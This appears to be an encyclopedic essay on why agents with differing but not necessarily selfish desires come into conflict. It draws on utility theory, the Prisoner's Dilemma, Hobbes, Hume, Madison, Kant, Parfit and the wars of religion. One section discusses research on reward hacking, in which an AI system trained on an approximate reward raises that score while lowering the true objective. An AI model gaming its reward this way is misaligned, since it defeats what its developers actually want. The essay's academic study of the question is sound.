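# Would rational agents avoid conflict? Why differing desires, and not only selfishness, bring agents into conflict

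## How desires conflict, with or without selfishness

Agents who share a world can want it to go in different ways, so they can come into conflict whether or not any of them wants anything for itself. Philosophers have made versions of this argument since the seventeenth century, against the view that people often hold that conflict comes from selfishness and that unselfish or sufficiently rational people would live in peace. Scholars of war have studied a related puzzle, why parties fight when fighting badly harms all of them, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same questions about AI systems that act for different people or have aims of their own. Whether desires clash is a separate question from whether the clash ends in a fight that everyone would rather have avoided, since desires can clash without leading to such a fight.

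### Two officials and one budget

Suppose two officials have to divide a public budget of 100. One wants to spend it on clinics for the poor, the other on schools for the poor. Neither stands to gain, because the result won't affect their salary, promotion or reputation, and neither will ever use the clinics or the schools. They still disagree, because money spent on clinics can't also be spent on schools.

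A *desire* here is a preference for the world to be one way rather than another. A *selfish desire* is one about the agent's own welfare, possessions or power. Many desires are not selfish, and some of those are not kind either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* lists wanting another person's suffering to end, wanting great works of art to survive, wanting to do one's duty and wanting revenge. It also distinguishes ultimate desires, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which an agent has because satisfying them leads to something else. The clinics official wants a budget line only so that sick people get well. An official who wanted clinics in order to become famous would have a selfish ultimate desire, but the example rules that out.

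The officials are not selfish merely because each is trying to get what he or she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes two soldiers near a live grenade. One throws himself on it to save the others, and the other pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. Each does what he most wants to do. If that were enough for selfishness, the two men would be equally selfish, and "everyone is selfish" would be true by definition.

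Economists make such cases exact with a *utility function*, a set of numbers that represents how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and is called its expected utility. Any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions (if it prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, it prefers A to C) behaves as though it had such a function. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, gives a *positive rescaling* of the original function, which represents the same preferences. A *rational agent* picks the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. This definition doesn't limit what the agent wants, so its utility function can depend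 on money for clinics as easily as on personal wealth.

Suppose the clinics official's utility is the amount spent on clinics, and the schools official's is the amount spent on schools. The clinics official most prefers a split of 100–0, and the schools official most prefers 0–100. They have a *conflict of desires* because no available outcome is both officials' first choice.

Even if each official also cared about the other's cause, they could still disagree about the budget. Suppose the clinics official values a unit spent on schools half as much as a unit spent on clinics. If clinics get *x* of the 100 units, the official's utility is *x* + (100 − *x*)/2, or 50 + *x*/2. This still rises with *x*, so the official ranks every full division of the budget exactly as before. Diminishing returns would do more to narrow the disagreement. If the first few clinics do far more good than the last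 few, the clinics official may like 70–30 best and the schools official 30–70, so they would still disagree about which division is best.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), Clifton defines a *costly conflict* as an outcome that every agent involved likes less than some other possible outcome. Suppose the officials quarrel until the treasury takes back 20 of the 100 and splits the rest evenly. Clinics and schools get 40 each, and both officials would have preferred 50 each. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, each by their own lights. Going from 40–40 to 50–50 is a Pareto improvement, but going from 50–50 to 60–40 is not, because the schools official loses. The officials' desires conflict over how to divide the full 100, but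 no division of the full amount is a costly conflict. In most disputes, some deal exists that both sides would prefer to fighting.

### Why different utility functions disagree somewhere

The officials' aims are directly opposed. Agents whose aims lie much closer together also disagree about something, provided that the options include gambles.

Suppose the officials now rank all the certain outcomes alike, with a full programme of clinics and schools first, a small pilot scheme second and no programme last. But on a scale from 0 for no programme to 1 for the full programme, the clinics official puts the pilot at 0.4 and the schools official puts it at 0.8. The treasury offers them a choice between the pilot and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the full programme and a 40 percent chance of no programme. The gamble is worth 0.6 to each, so the clinics official wants the gamble and the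 schools official wants the pilot.

Suppose Ana and Ben have utility functions *u* and *v* over the same finite set of outcomes and all gambles among them, and neither agent is indifferent among all the outcomes. Unless *v* is a positive rescaling of *u* (*v* = *au* + *b* for some numbers *a* > 0 and *b*), there are two gambles that Ana and Ben rank in opposite ways.

To prove it, suppose that there were no such pair.

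1. Take the outcomes that Ana likes best and, if there are several, choose the one among them that Ben likes best. Call it *B*. If Ben liked some other outcome more than *B*, Ana would have to like it less than *B*, and the two outcomes would be an opposed pair. So *B* is best for both. By the same reasoning some outcome *W* is worst for both.
2. Neither function is constant, so both agents prefer *B* to *W*. Rescale both functions so that *B* has utility 1 and *W* has utility 0.
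3. Take any outcome *X*. If it has different utilities for Ana and Ben, pick a number *p* halfway between the two, and consider the gamble that yields *B* with probability *p* and *W* otherwise. This gamble is worth *p* to both agents. One of them values *X* at less than *p* and prefers the gamble, the other values *X* at more than *p* and prefers *X*. That is an opposed pair, which the supposition excluded.
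4. So every outcome has the same utility for both after rescaling, and *v* was a positive rescaling of *u* all along.

Mixing the best option with the worst is a standard device in utility theory, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) applied it to machine learning in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Developers often train an AI system to score highly on a reward function that only approximates what they want. Skalse and colleagues asked when a change in the system's behaviour could raise the approximate score but lower the true one. They proved that if the system may use any policy (any rule for choosing actions, including randomised rules), such a change is impossible only if the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

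The proof guarantees only that an opposed pair exists among all conceivable gambles, and the agents may never face it. In the pilot example, if the treasury simply offers the full programme, both officials take it and never learn that they differ.

The gambles are also essential. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot and the owner never rank two combinations in opposite orders, although their utility functions differ. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. Gambles create disagreement even when the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom. The owner prefers a certainty of cleaning the kitchen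 to a 50 percent chance of cleaning the attic, while the robot prefers the gamble. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies (with at least two that lead to different behaviour) and any reward function, there is a different, non-constant reward function that never reverses the original function's ranking of those policies. How far differing aims must clash therefore depends a good deal on the choices open to the agents.

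The proof also sets no minimum size for the disagreement. Confining the agents to nearly ideal options does not make them agree, as Skalse and colleagues also showed for their policies, but it can make the disagreement very small. Suppose we replace the pilot and the gamble each with a 99 percent chance of the full programme and a 1 percent chance of the original option. The officials still rank the two in opposite ways, but the difference now matters a hundredth as much to each. Few people would argue over it for long, let alone fight. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about reward functions, writing that the possibility of two diverging is "far from a guarantee" that they will.

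### Selfishness as a special case

Ana and Ben are hungry, and there is one loaf, too small to share. Each says "I want the bread". The two may be alike in every trait, but "I" refers to Ana when Ana says it and to Ben when Ben does, so they want different worlds, each the one in which the speaker eats. Ana's utility function gives 1 to the world where she eats and 0 to the world where Ben does, and Ben's reverses these numbers. Two utility functions over two outcomes can't be further apart. Kant illustrates the same kind of conflict with a joke in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. Francis I of France is supposed to have pledged, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", when he and the emperor Charles V both wanted Milan.

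Selfishness leads to conflict because selfish agents, even identical ones, want different things for the world, whereas agents with one identical goal for the world have no conflict of desires. A perfectly selfish agent and its exact copy would compete for every loaf of bread, since each would want the bread for itself. But if the agent's only goal were that as many hungry people as possible should eat, it and its copy would agree on which available outcome was best.

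Moral philosophers similarly distinguish views that give everyone a common aim from views that give each person a distinct one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) places egoism, the view that each person has reason to promote only their own welfare, in the second group, and the view that everyone has reason to promote the general welfare in the first. The entry also gives an example of distinct aims that is not egoistic, in which I am required to care for my family and you for yours. Two parents who both want the last place at a school for their own child are in the same position as Ana and Ben with the loaf, though neither parent wants anything for themselves.

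Selfishness partly deserves its reputation for causing conflict. Human bodies need much the same things, so selfish people tend to want the same scarce objects, each for themselves, and few things produce incompatible demands more reliably. But removing selfishness would not end conflict. The parents and the two officials would still have conflicting desires, and honest moral disagreement can also divide good people.

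### The same goal with different beliefs

Even rational agents who share a goal can disagree. In another version of the example, both officials want only to minimize child deaths. The clinics official believes that the budget would prevent 50 deaths if spent on clinics and 30 if spent on schools. The schools official believes the reverse. Both are rational and have the same utility function, but they recommend opposite budgets.

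Both officials would be happiest with the same outcome but disagree about which action leads to it, so their desires do not conflict in the sense defined above. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to a gamble's outcomes, and these officials assign different probabilities to the outcomes of a vote for clinics. A good trial of clinics against schools could end their dispute, but no trial would settle a dispute between officials who simply care about different things.

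Agents may not always be able to convey their evidence to each other. The forum question *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?* describes a community that has merged all its members' utility functions into one and then divided up the work. The members specialise until they can no longer follow one another's reasoning. For example, a decision theorist insists on knowing something about the future of AI that machine learning researchers do not, and the researchers ignore the theorist. Although everyone acts in good faith, they can all see that argument will not settle the matter, and each side may see a case for imposing its own way.

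The question includes no example of this happening, but the reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes. If the clinics official is sure that clinics save more children, then overruling the schools official serves the schools official's own goal, and slanting the evidence might serve it too. But a struggle would use up money that both want to spend on children, and disagreement from a colleague known to share the goal is some evidence that one has made a mistake. Common goals give agents good reasons to settle but don't guarantee that they will.

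### When different desires help

Different desires can also make agreement easy. Ohio State University's *Getting To Yes* (2014), a page about the negotiation manual of that name, tells a story popular with negotiation teachers, in which two children cut an orange in half and go home satisfied. One eats the fruit and throws away the peel, while the other uses the peel for a cake and throws away the fruit. Each could have had twice as much of the part they wanted, so they missed a Pareto improvement. Although nobody was angry, this was technically a costly conflict by Clifton's definition, which is about waste rather than hostility.

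McNeal's *What Makes a Negotiation Win-Win?* gives the story a happier ending. The mother asks each child what the orange is for, peels it, and gives the fruit to the one who wants juice and the peel to the one who wants cake. Both children get everything they wanted because their desires differ. If both had wanted juice, the mother could not have fully satisfied them both, whatever she asked. McNeal calls the example simple, and contrasts the children with unrelated adults negotiating over intellectual property that has great sentimental value.

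Whether agents conflict therefore depends on whether their demands can all be met in the world they share. Russell (1954), in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, borrowed Leibniz's word "compossible" for desires that one state of affairs can satisfy together. Two partners who both want their firm to prosper have compossible desires, but two rivals who each want to be richer than the other do not. The citizens of a country at war have compossible desires for victory, but those desires are incompatible with the enemy's. Desires can conflict even between people who feel benevolently towards each other, though Russell held that such people's desires are compossible. If two friends on a sinking boat have one life jacket, and each wants the other to wear it, at least one of them will be disappointed.

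Whether desires can all be satisfied together depends on circumstances as much as on the desires. If clinics and schools need 100 each and the treasury finds another 100, the officials have nothing left to dispute, though neither has changed their mind.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents who each choose rationally may fail to reach an outcome they would both prefer. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation discussed in 1950 and the mathematician Albert Tucker named. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser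 charge. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Whether a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends only on how each agent ranks four results. An agent gets *T* (temptation) if it alone defects, *R* (reward) if both cooperate, *P* (punishment) if both defect, and *S* (sucker) if it alone cooperates. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* for both agents. Each agent then does better by defecting whatever the other does, because *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*, and it can work this out from its own payoffs alone. But because *R* > *P* for both, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement.

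The example of the prisoners is misleading because they want to save themselves, so selfishness can seem to be the cause of the problem. The letters stand for whatever the agents care about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who rationally pursue goals of any sort can all do worse than if they had not done so. The two officials can face the same problem. Suppose each decides whether to lobby the treasury, and each official who lobbies uses up 10 of the budget. An official who lobbies alone gets 70 of the remaining 90. If both lobby, or neither does, they split what is left evenly.

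| | Schools official holds back | Schools official lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinics official holds back** | clinics 50, schools 50 | clinics 20, schools 70 |
| **Clinics official lobbies** | clinics 70, schools 20 | clinics 40, schools 40 |

Lobbying gets the clinics 70 instead of 50 if the other official doesn't lobby, and 40 instead of 20 if the other does. The same holds for the schools, so both officials lobby. This wastes 20 and leaves the clinics and schools with less to spend on the poor, even though neither official has a selfish motive.

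An enforceable promise to hold back would solve the problem, so Clifton treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as the classic case of agents who cannot commit to a deal they would both like. Playing repeatedly can also help, because each player can then reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

A shared goal would remove the dilemma. If both officials cared only about the total spent on clinics and schools, each cell of the table would have the same value for both. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires cells in which one agent gets *T* and the other gets a smaller payoff, *S*, so it could not arise if their payoffs were always equal. Here the total is 100 if neither lobbies, 90 if one does and 80 if both do, so neither official would lobby.

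Partial concern for the other's cause stops the lobbying only if it is strong enough. Suppose each official values a unit spent on the other cause at *w* times a unit spent on their own. Lobbying alone is then worth 70 + 20*w*, and mutual restraint 50 + 50*w*. Mutual lobbying is worth 40 + 40*w*, and holding back while the other lobbies 20 + 70*w*. Lobbying is better in both comparisons when *w* is below two thirds, so officials who care half as much about the other's cause as about their own still waste the 20. Above two thirds, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, but for any *w* below 1 each would still rather have the whole 100 for their own cause.

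## 1651 to 1795: Hobbes, Hume, Madison and Kant on the source of conflict

Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War, argued that people without a government would be at war. Chapter 13 of his *Leviathan* (1651) gives the argument in five steps.

1. People are roughly equal. The weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is safe and everybody can hope to get what they want.
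2. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. When a farmer plants a good field, others are likely to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life or liberty too. The new holders then face the same danger from the next group. Hobbes calls this cause of fighting competition.
3. Everybody can foresee such attacks, and the safest policy is to master other people before they strike. Hobbes calls this cause "diffidence", an old word for distrust. A few people also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who would have been happy with a modest holding must then expand as well, because they could not survive for long on defence alone.
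4. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they hurt those who show contempt. This third cause is glory. It makes people fight over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion.
5. Without a common power that everyone fears, these causes keep people in a state of war. Hobbes means a known readiness to fight, as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days and not one shower. Nobody farms, builds or trades much when others may take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

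Everyone in this state of war would prefer peace. Hobbes writes in an earlier book, *De Cive*, that nobody thinks a war of all against all is good for himself. Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people towards peace, and they can work out the terms by reasoning. Each gives up the right to take whatever he likes if the others do too. Since people easily break their word, they also need a ruler who can punish them for it. Two farmers under such a ruler may still want the same field, but neither has to kill the other to feel safe.

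### Which steps need selfishness

The first step concerns what people can do to each other, so it needs no assumption about motives. In the second, Hobbes says that people mostly seek their own survival and sometimes only their pleasure, but the reasoning works for any two ends that cannot both be met. For example, two charities compete if one wants an empty building for a hospital and the other wants the same building for an orphanage. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that people most often wish to hurt each other because they want the same thing and can neither share nor divide it. He concludes that the strongest must have it and that only fighting can show who is strongest. This does not follow, since the charities could draw lots, but lots help only if the loser will respect the result.

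Distrust can also cause conflict between unselfish agents. Suppose two guardians each want only to keep the 100 people of their own village alive, and would die for them. If neither attacks, everyone lives. If only one attacks, 80 people survive in his village and 20 in the other. If both attack, 60 survive in each. A guardian who thinks that the other will attack with probability *q* expects to save 100 − 80*q* of his people by waiting and 80 − 20*q* by attacking. Attacking is better once *q* exceeds one third, so mutual fear is enough to start a fight. This is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each guardian would rather that both waited, and would wait if he were sure that the other would.

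The guardians would be slower to attack if they cared about more people. If each cared equally about both villages, waiting would save 200 − 100*q* people in total and attacking would save 100 + 20*q*, so a guardian would attack only if *q* were greater than five sixths. Each would also have less to fear from the other, if each knew what the other cared about.

Of Hobbes's causes of conflict, only glory is self-regarding by nature, because it is a desire for other people's good opinion. But Hobbes says people also fight for glory when someone slights their family, friends, nation or profession.

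Hobbes may have thought that all desire was selfish. In chapter 14 he writes that the object of every voluntary act is "some good to himself". Scholars long took him for a psychological egoist, someone who holds that people ultimately desire only their own good, but most now reject that reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. In its account, Hobbes assumes that people love those close to them but have limited benevolence towards everyone else. Scholars also disagree about why his state of nature leads to conflict. People may be too short-sighted to see their own interest, rational but caught in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, or driven by pride and envy to act against their calmer judgement.

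Hobbes's argument does not require egoism. Quintaneiro (2023), in *A Revised Hobbesian Argument for Conflict Among Humans*, rebuilds it from four main premises: people try to satisfy their desires as fully as they can, each believes that some of his desires are incompatible with some of everyone else's, nobody trusts anybody else to keep every agreement, and some people want glory. Only the last concerns the content of people's desires. Quintaneiro then rejects the premise of universal distrust and argues that the reasoning applies better to groups than to individuals. He also quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's objection that people who saw no violence for long enough would stop fearing it. The misery Hobbes describes therefore requires a good deal of actual fighting, which incompatible desires alone don't guarantee.

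### Religious opinion and the fear of hell

Hobbes worried about disagreement at least as much as about greed. In *De Cive*, he writes that disagreeing with a man on many subjects is as good as calling him a fool, and that the fiercest wars are between sects of one religion or factions of one state. Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, concludes that disagreement is Hobbes's primary source of war, ahead of scarcity and natural selfishness, because people take it as a sign of contempt. The passage on sects supports this reading. But in the next paragraph Hobbes says that the most common reason people want to hurt each other is that they want the same thing, so competition can't have been a minor cause for him. *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* adds that Hobbes changed his mind between books, and that *Leviathan* drops an earlier argument that vain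 people who seek domination are the main cause of war.

Religion also threatens Hobbes's remedy. A ruler keeps the peace by threatening punishment, and in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* Hobbes notes that love of ease and fear of death make people willing to obey. These selfish motives favour peace. But the threat of execution will have little effect on a subject who expects to go to hell for obeying the king. Hobbes accepts in chapter 43 that it would be madness to obey a command if doing so meant damnation. He calls the difficulty of obeying both God and man the most frequent pretext for civil war in Christian countries. In chapter 29, he warns that a state will collapse if subjects judge good and evil for themselves, claim private inspiration from God, or serve a church that makes its own laws alongside the king's.

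Hobbes tried to resolve the clash between religion and law by reducing what religion demands. He argues that salvation requires only faith in Christ and obedience to laws, and that God's laws command obedience to the ruler, so a Christian almost never has to choose between obeying God and obeying the ruler. If everyone believed this, the clash would largely disappear. But many of his contemporaries believed that salvation depended on correct worship, and no ruler could settle that question by punishing them.

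### Butler on self-love

Fear for one's own soul is still a selfish desire, but the Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler, preaching in the 1720s, denied that all desires are selfish. His *Fifteen Sermons* distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, ambition, friendship and revenge, which aim at things outside the self. People get pleasure from satisfying these passions only because they already want the object, so the pleasure can't be what they wanted in the first place. Someone with no appetite for food, for example, would enjoy eating it no more than swallowing a stone.

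Butler also anticipates the reply that a man's passions are his own, so he serves only himself when he follows them. If we spoke that way, all action would be selfish by definition, as with the two soldiers and the grenade, and we would need new words to distinguish calculating one's advantage from rushing to certain ruin for a friend.

Butler treats hatred in the same way. A man may ruin himself to destroy an enemy, and Butler considers him exactly as disinterested as one who ruins himself to save a friend. An unselfish desire can therefore be a desire to do harm, and more self-love would sometimes prevent that harm, because a man who cared more about his own happiness would be less willing to sacrifice it for revenge. In the preface to the sermons, Butler complains that people care too little about their own good as well as the good of others. He wanted to show that benevolence need not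 compete with self-love, because helping others can make a person happy, and one person's enjoyment of sunlight takes none of it from anyone else. He did not conclude that benevolence causes conflict.

### The wars of religion

Between 1562 and 1598 Catholics and Huguenots (French Calvinists) fought eight civil wars in France. In the massacres that began on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572, Catholics killed thousands of Huguenots in Paris and about a dozen other towns. Many of those involved in the wars believed that they were serving God and protecting other people. Three centuries earlier, Thomas Aquinas had argued that heretics did something worse than forgers, whom rulers executed, because forgers corrupted money, which supports life in this world, while heretics corrupted the faith on which eternal life depends. Anyone who accepts that premise will think that letting a heretic preach puts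 other people in grave danger.

In *The Rites of Violence* (1973), the historian Natalie Zemon Davis found that the crowds in French towns' religious riots saw themselves as defending true doctrine and cleansing their community of pollution. Catholic crowds did more of the killing, and Protestant crowds more often smashed images and altars, which they regarded as idols. Both feared God's anger at a town that tolerated such pollution.

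A Catholic and a Calvinist could both want souls to reach heaven and people to worship God as he commands. They disagreed about what he commands, much as the two officials disagreed about how to save children, but they could not run a trial to find out who was right. Over the years, many believers also came to want their own church to win for its own sake, and then their desires conflicted as well as their beliefs.

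Historians disagree about how much of the fighting religion explains. French noble families, above all the Guise and the Bourbon, competed for control of the crown after Henry II died in 1559, and the wars grew worse after 1584, when the Protestant Henry of Navarre became heir to the throne. Mack Holt, in *The French Wars of Religion* (1995), still puts religion at the centre, though he means religion as a community of believers more than as a set of doctrines. The Thirty Years War, which devastated Germany between 1618 and 1648, is harder to explain by religion alone. Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor, then joined the war against him. In 1629 the emperor also ordered Protestants to return church lands they had taken since 1552. In *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), Peter Wilson argues that this was not primarily a religious war and stresses the dispute over how to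 govern the Holy Roman Empire.

Because ambitious nobles used pious followers, and pious people needed the nobles' armies, we can't tell from the wars whether unselfish people would have fought as much. But the wars do show that concern for other people's souls didn't prevent killing, and that it gave some people a reason to kill those they would otherwise have left alone.

The settlements that reduced the fighting mostly left beliefs as they were. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each German prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and let subjects who disagreed move away. In France, the Edict of Nantes (1598) gave Huguenots freedom of conscience, worship in specified places, access to public office and some fortified towns. The Peace of Westphalia (1648) extended protection to Calvinists and used the situation in 1624 to decide where each church could worship. It also stopped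 either side from outvoting the other on religious questions in the imperial assembly.

Catholics and Protestants could not both make their faith the only one in a kingdom, but they could divide its towns, offices and buildings. Benjamin Kaplan's *Divided by Faith* (2007) describes Dutch Catholics worshipping in churches hidden behind the fronts of ordinary houses, and German towns where Catholics and Protestants used the same church at different hours. Both sides still thought of each other as heretics and would have preferred a country of their own faith, but they could live with these arrangements more easily than with another war.

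Exhaustion and stronger governments, along with the settlements, helped reduce the fighting. The settlements did not always last. War returned to Germany in 1618, sixty-three years after Augsburg. The French crown took the Huguenots' fortresses in the 1620s, after new rebellions, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict, when the Huguenots no longer had the means to enforce it. Modern statistics on whether religious or ethnic diversity makes civil war more likely provide another test of how much such differences matter.

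### Hume on benevolence and abundance

David Hume gave the best-known argument that enough benevolence would make the rules of property unnecessary. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he first imagines that nature supplies everybody with everything they could want. Nobody would then bother to mark things as mine or yours, just as nobody normally does with air. He next imagines that goods remain scarce but that everyone cares as much about each other person's interests as about their own. Hume argues that he would then have no reason to put up boundary stones between his neighbour's field and his own.

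Hume thought rules of justice are useful only when people are somewhat selfish, or generous only to those close to them, and when goods are scarce but not hopelessly so. Philosophers now call these conditions the *circumstances of justice*. When scarcity is hopeless, as it is for starving survivors of a shipwreck, people will ignore property rules.

Hume's argument works if the neighbours agree about what is good for people. Both then want to maximise the same total, the combined welfare of the two households, so they share one utility function and their desires do not conflict.

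Hume's argument that generous neighbours would need no boundary stones between their fields fails if they disagree about what is good for others. Two neighbours might love each other's children as much as their own, but one wants all the children to grow up under strict religious discipline and the other wants them all to question everything, each for the children's own good. Neither is selfish, and their generosity gives them more to quarrel about, because a parent who cared only about his own children would leave the neighbour's alone. More goods wouldn't help, since nothing is in short supply. The neighbours would still need rules, like the boundaries between fields, to settle which parent decides for which child.

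John Rawls, the American political philosopher, made the missing condition explicit in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wrote that disputes about justice would not arise in an association of saints if the saints agreed on a common ideal. The agreement is what prevents the disputes, since saints with rival ideals would still have much to disagree about.

Hume knew that opinions divide people even when nothing else does. His essay "Of Parties in General" (1741) separates parties based on interest from parties based on principle, and he finds the second kind much harder to understand. He observes that two travellers going in opposite directions can pass each other if the road is wide enough, but two men with opposite religious principles can't pass so easily, even though there seems to be room for both. This baffled Hume because he was thinking of beliefs that require nothing of other people.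 Someone who thinks that another man is leading children to hell has a reason to stop him.

### Madison's factions and angels

James Madison, later president of the United States, wrote the newspaper essay *Federalist* 10 in 1787 to defend the proposed American constitution. The essay defines a faction as a group of citizens who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the good of the whole community. Madison says a government could remove the causes of faction in two ways. It could abolish liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or it could give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which is impossible.

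Madison argues that because human reason is fallible, people who are free to use it will form different opinions. Self-love influences those opinions, and people become passionate about them. People also have different abilities, which lead them to acquire different amounts and kinds of property. He calls the unequal distribution of property the most common and durable source of factions, but he also lists zeal for different opinions about religion and government, and loyalty to rival leaders. He adds that where nothing substantial divides people, frivolous differences have been enough to start violent conflicts.

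Since the causes of faction will remain, Madison proposes to control its effects. In a large republic with many groups, it is harder for any one of them to form a majority and oppress the rest. *Federalist* 51 (1788) applies this to religion, where he expects having many sects to protect each of them, and to government, where officials with rival ambitions are meant to check each other.

Madison wrote in *Federalist* 51 that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. This remark is hard to square with *Federalist* 10. Madison was thinking of theft and abuse of power, which angels would not commit. But unless they were also infallible, they would form different opinions about religion and government, and by his own account differences of opinion produce factions. The remark is true only if Madison's angels always agree as well as being good. Kavka, the critic of Hobbes whom Quintaneiro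 quotes, later wrote a full reply to the remark.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that even good people need a state. According to Ripstein's *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Kant held that life without public law is defective however good and right-loving people are. If I fence off an unowned field, my private act alone doesn't give you a duty to keep out. If someone takes the field from me, nobody has the authority to enforce my right on behalf of everyone. And if you and I honestly disagree about where the boundary runs, neither of us has to accept the other's judgement. A state addresses these problems with a legislature, an executive and courts.

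Baxley (2017), in *Why Even Kantian Angels Need the State*, argues that even perfectly virtuous people need a state. Without one, each person's freedom would depend on the good will of the others, and Kant wanted it guaranteed. This is a rather weak explanation of why angels would come into conflict, because perfectly virtuous people would presumably respect each other's freedom anyway, as Baxley largely concedes. A boundary dispute is better evidence, because two angels can both want to respect the true boundary and still put the fence in different places.

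### Kant's two kings and his nation of devils

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues against basing morality on the desire for happiness. Everybody has this desire, but each person wants his own happiness, so the shared desire may lead to conflict instead of supplying a law for everyone. Kant jokes that Francis I and Charles V "agreed" in this way, since both wanted Milan. The two monarchs fought four wars between 1521 and 1544 in which Milan was a principal prize. Both were Catholic, so a difference of faith did not cause the conflict.

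The kings express their wishes in the same words but want different things, as Ana and Ben do with the loaf. Two missionaries from different churches who both say "I want my church to convert this island" also want different things, though neither need be selfish.

Kant's other example, by contrast, shows how selfish agents could avoid conflict. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he writes that even a nation of devils could set up a state, if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws to protect it from the others, but would secretly like to exempt itself from them. The task is to arrange the laws so that the devils' selfish aims check each other, and they behave in public as though they had no bad intentions.

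The two lobbying officials show how this might work. Each could gain 20 for his own cause by lobbying, whatever the other did, so both lobbied and the budget shrank. Suppose the treasury now takes 25 from the cause of any official who lobbies. If his rival holds back, an official gets 45 for his cause by lobbying and 50 by holding back. If his rival lobbies, he gets 15 by lobbying and 20 by holding back. Both officials therefore hold back, and each cause gets 50 without anyone paying the fine, though each official would still take the whole budget if he could.

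The law can deter the devils only if they care about what it can take from them. Kant's devils do, because they want to survive. Butler's avenger, who accepts his own ruin to destroy an enemy, would not be deterred, and neither would a believer who welcomes martyrdom. In this respect, selfishness makes people easier to govern. Someone must also enforce the law, and in a nation of devils the enforcers would be devils too. Kant recognized this difficulty in a 1784 essay, where he wrote that man is an animal who needs a master, and that the master is also an animal who needs a master. Madison's answer was to have those who hold power check one another.

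States had no master above them. Hobbes had compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. In *Perpetual Peace* Kant proposed a federation of free states to end war, but he gave it no power to coerce its members. Two rulers who both wanted Milan, as Francis I and Charles V did, could have joined it and still fought over the city.

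## From 1984: whether unselfish people would still come into conflict

Francis I and Charles V each wanted Milan for himself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described people who want nothing for themselves and still get in each other's way. In one of his examples, two parents who cannot communicate must each choose between benefiting their own child and benefiting the other's child somewhat more. Parfit ranks the outcomes without assigning numbers, but suppose each parent can give their own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2.

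| | You help your own child | You help my child |
|---|---|---|
| **I help my own child** | mine 1, yours 1 | mine 3, yours 0 |
| **I help your child** | mine 0, yours 3 | mine 2, yours 2 |

My child gets 1 more if I help my own, whatever you do. The same is true for your child, so if we are both devoted parents, each child gets 1 when each could have had 2. By Clifton's definition this is a costly conflict, although we never meet and neither wishes the other's child harm.

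The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Parfit retells the original story with the prisoners' lawyers making the choices. Each lawyer does what is best for the client, and both clients end up worse off than if neither lawyer had done so. Governments that put their own citizens first can harm all their citizens in the same way. Parfit concludes that the trouble comes from giving some people priority, whether people give it to themselves or to others.

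As with the lobbying officials, enough concern for the other side removes the dilemma. Here, a parent would help the other child if they gave that child's benefit more than half the weight they gave the same benefit to their own. But Parfit also describes a case where this would be very hard. Two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If each saves one of their own, two children live when six could have. Parfit thinks that a loving parent might find it impossible not to save their own child, and that it is still better on the whole for parents to love their children.

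Parfit thought dilemmas were unlikely between two parents but common among many. Suppose ten parents can each spend some money on their own child, for a benefit of 1, or put it towards a well that benefits each of the ten children by 0.2. If everyone pays for the well, each child gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. But a parent who pays gives up 1 for their own child in return for 0.2. If six parents pay, their children get 1.2 each and the other four children get 2.2. Parfit proposes that parents should pay if they expect enough others to pay that the payers' children do better than if nobody had paid, which here takes six payers in total.

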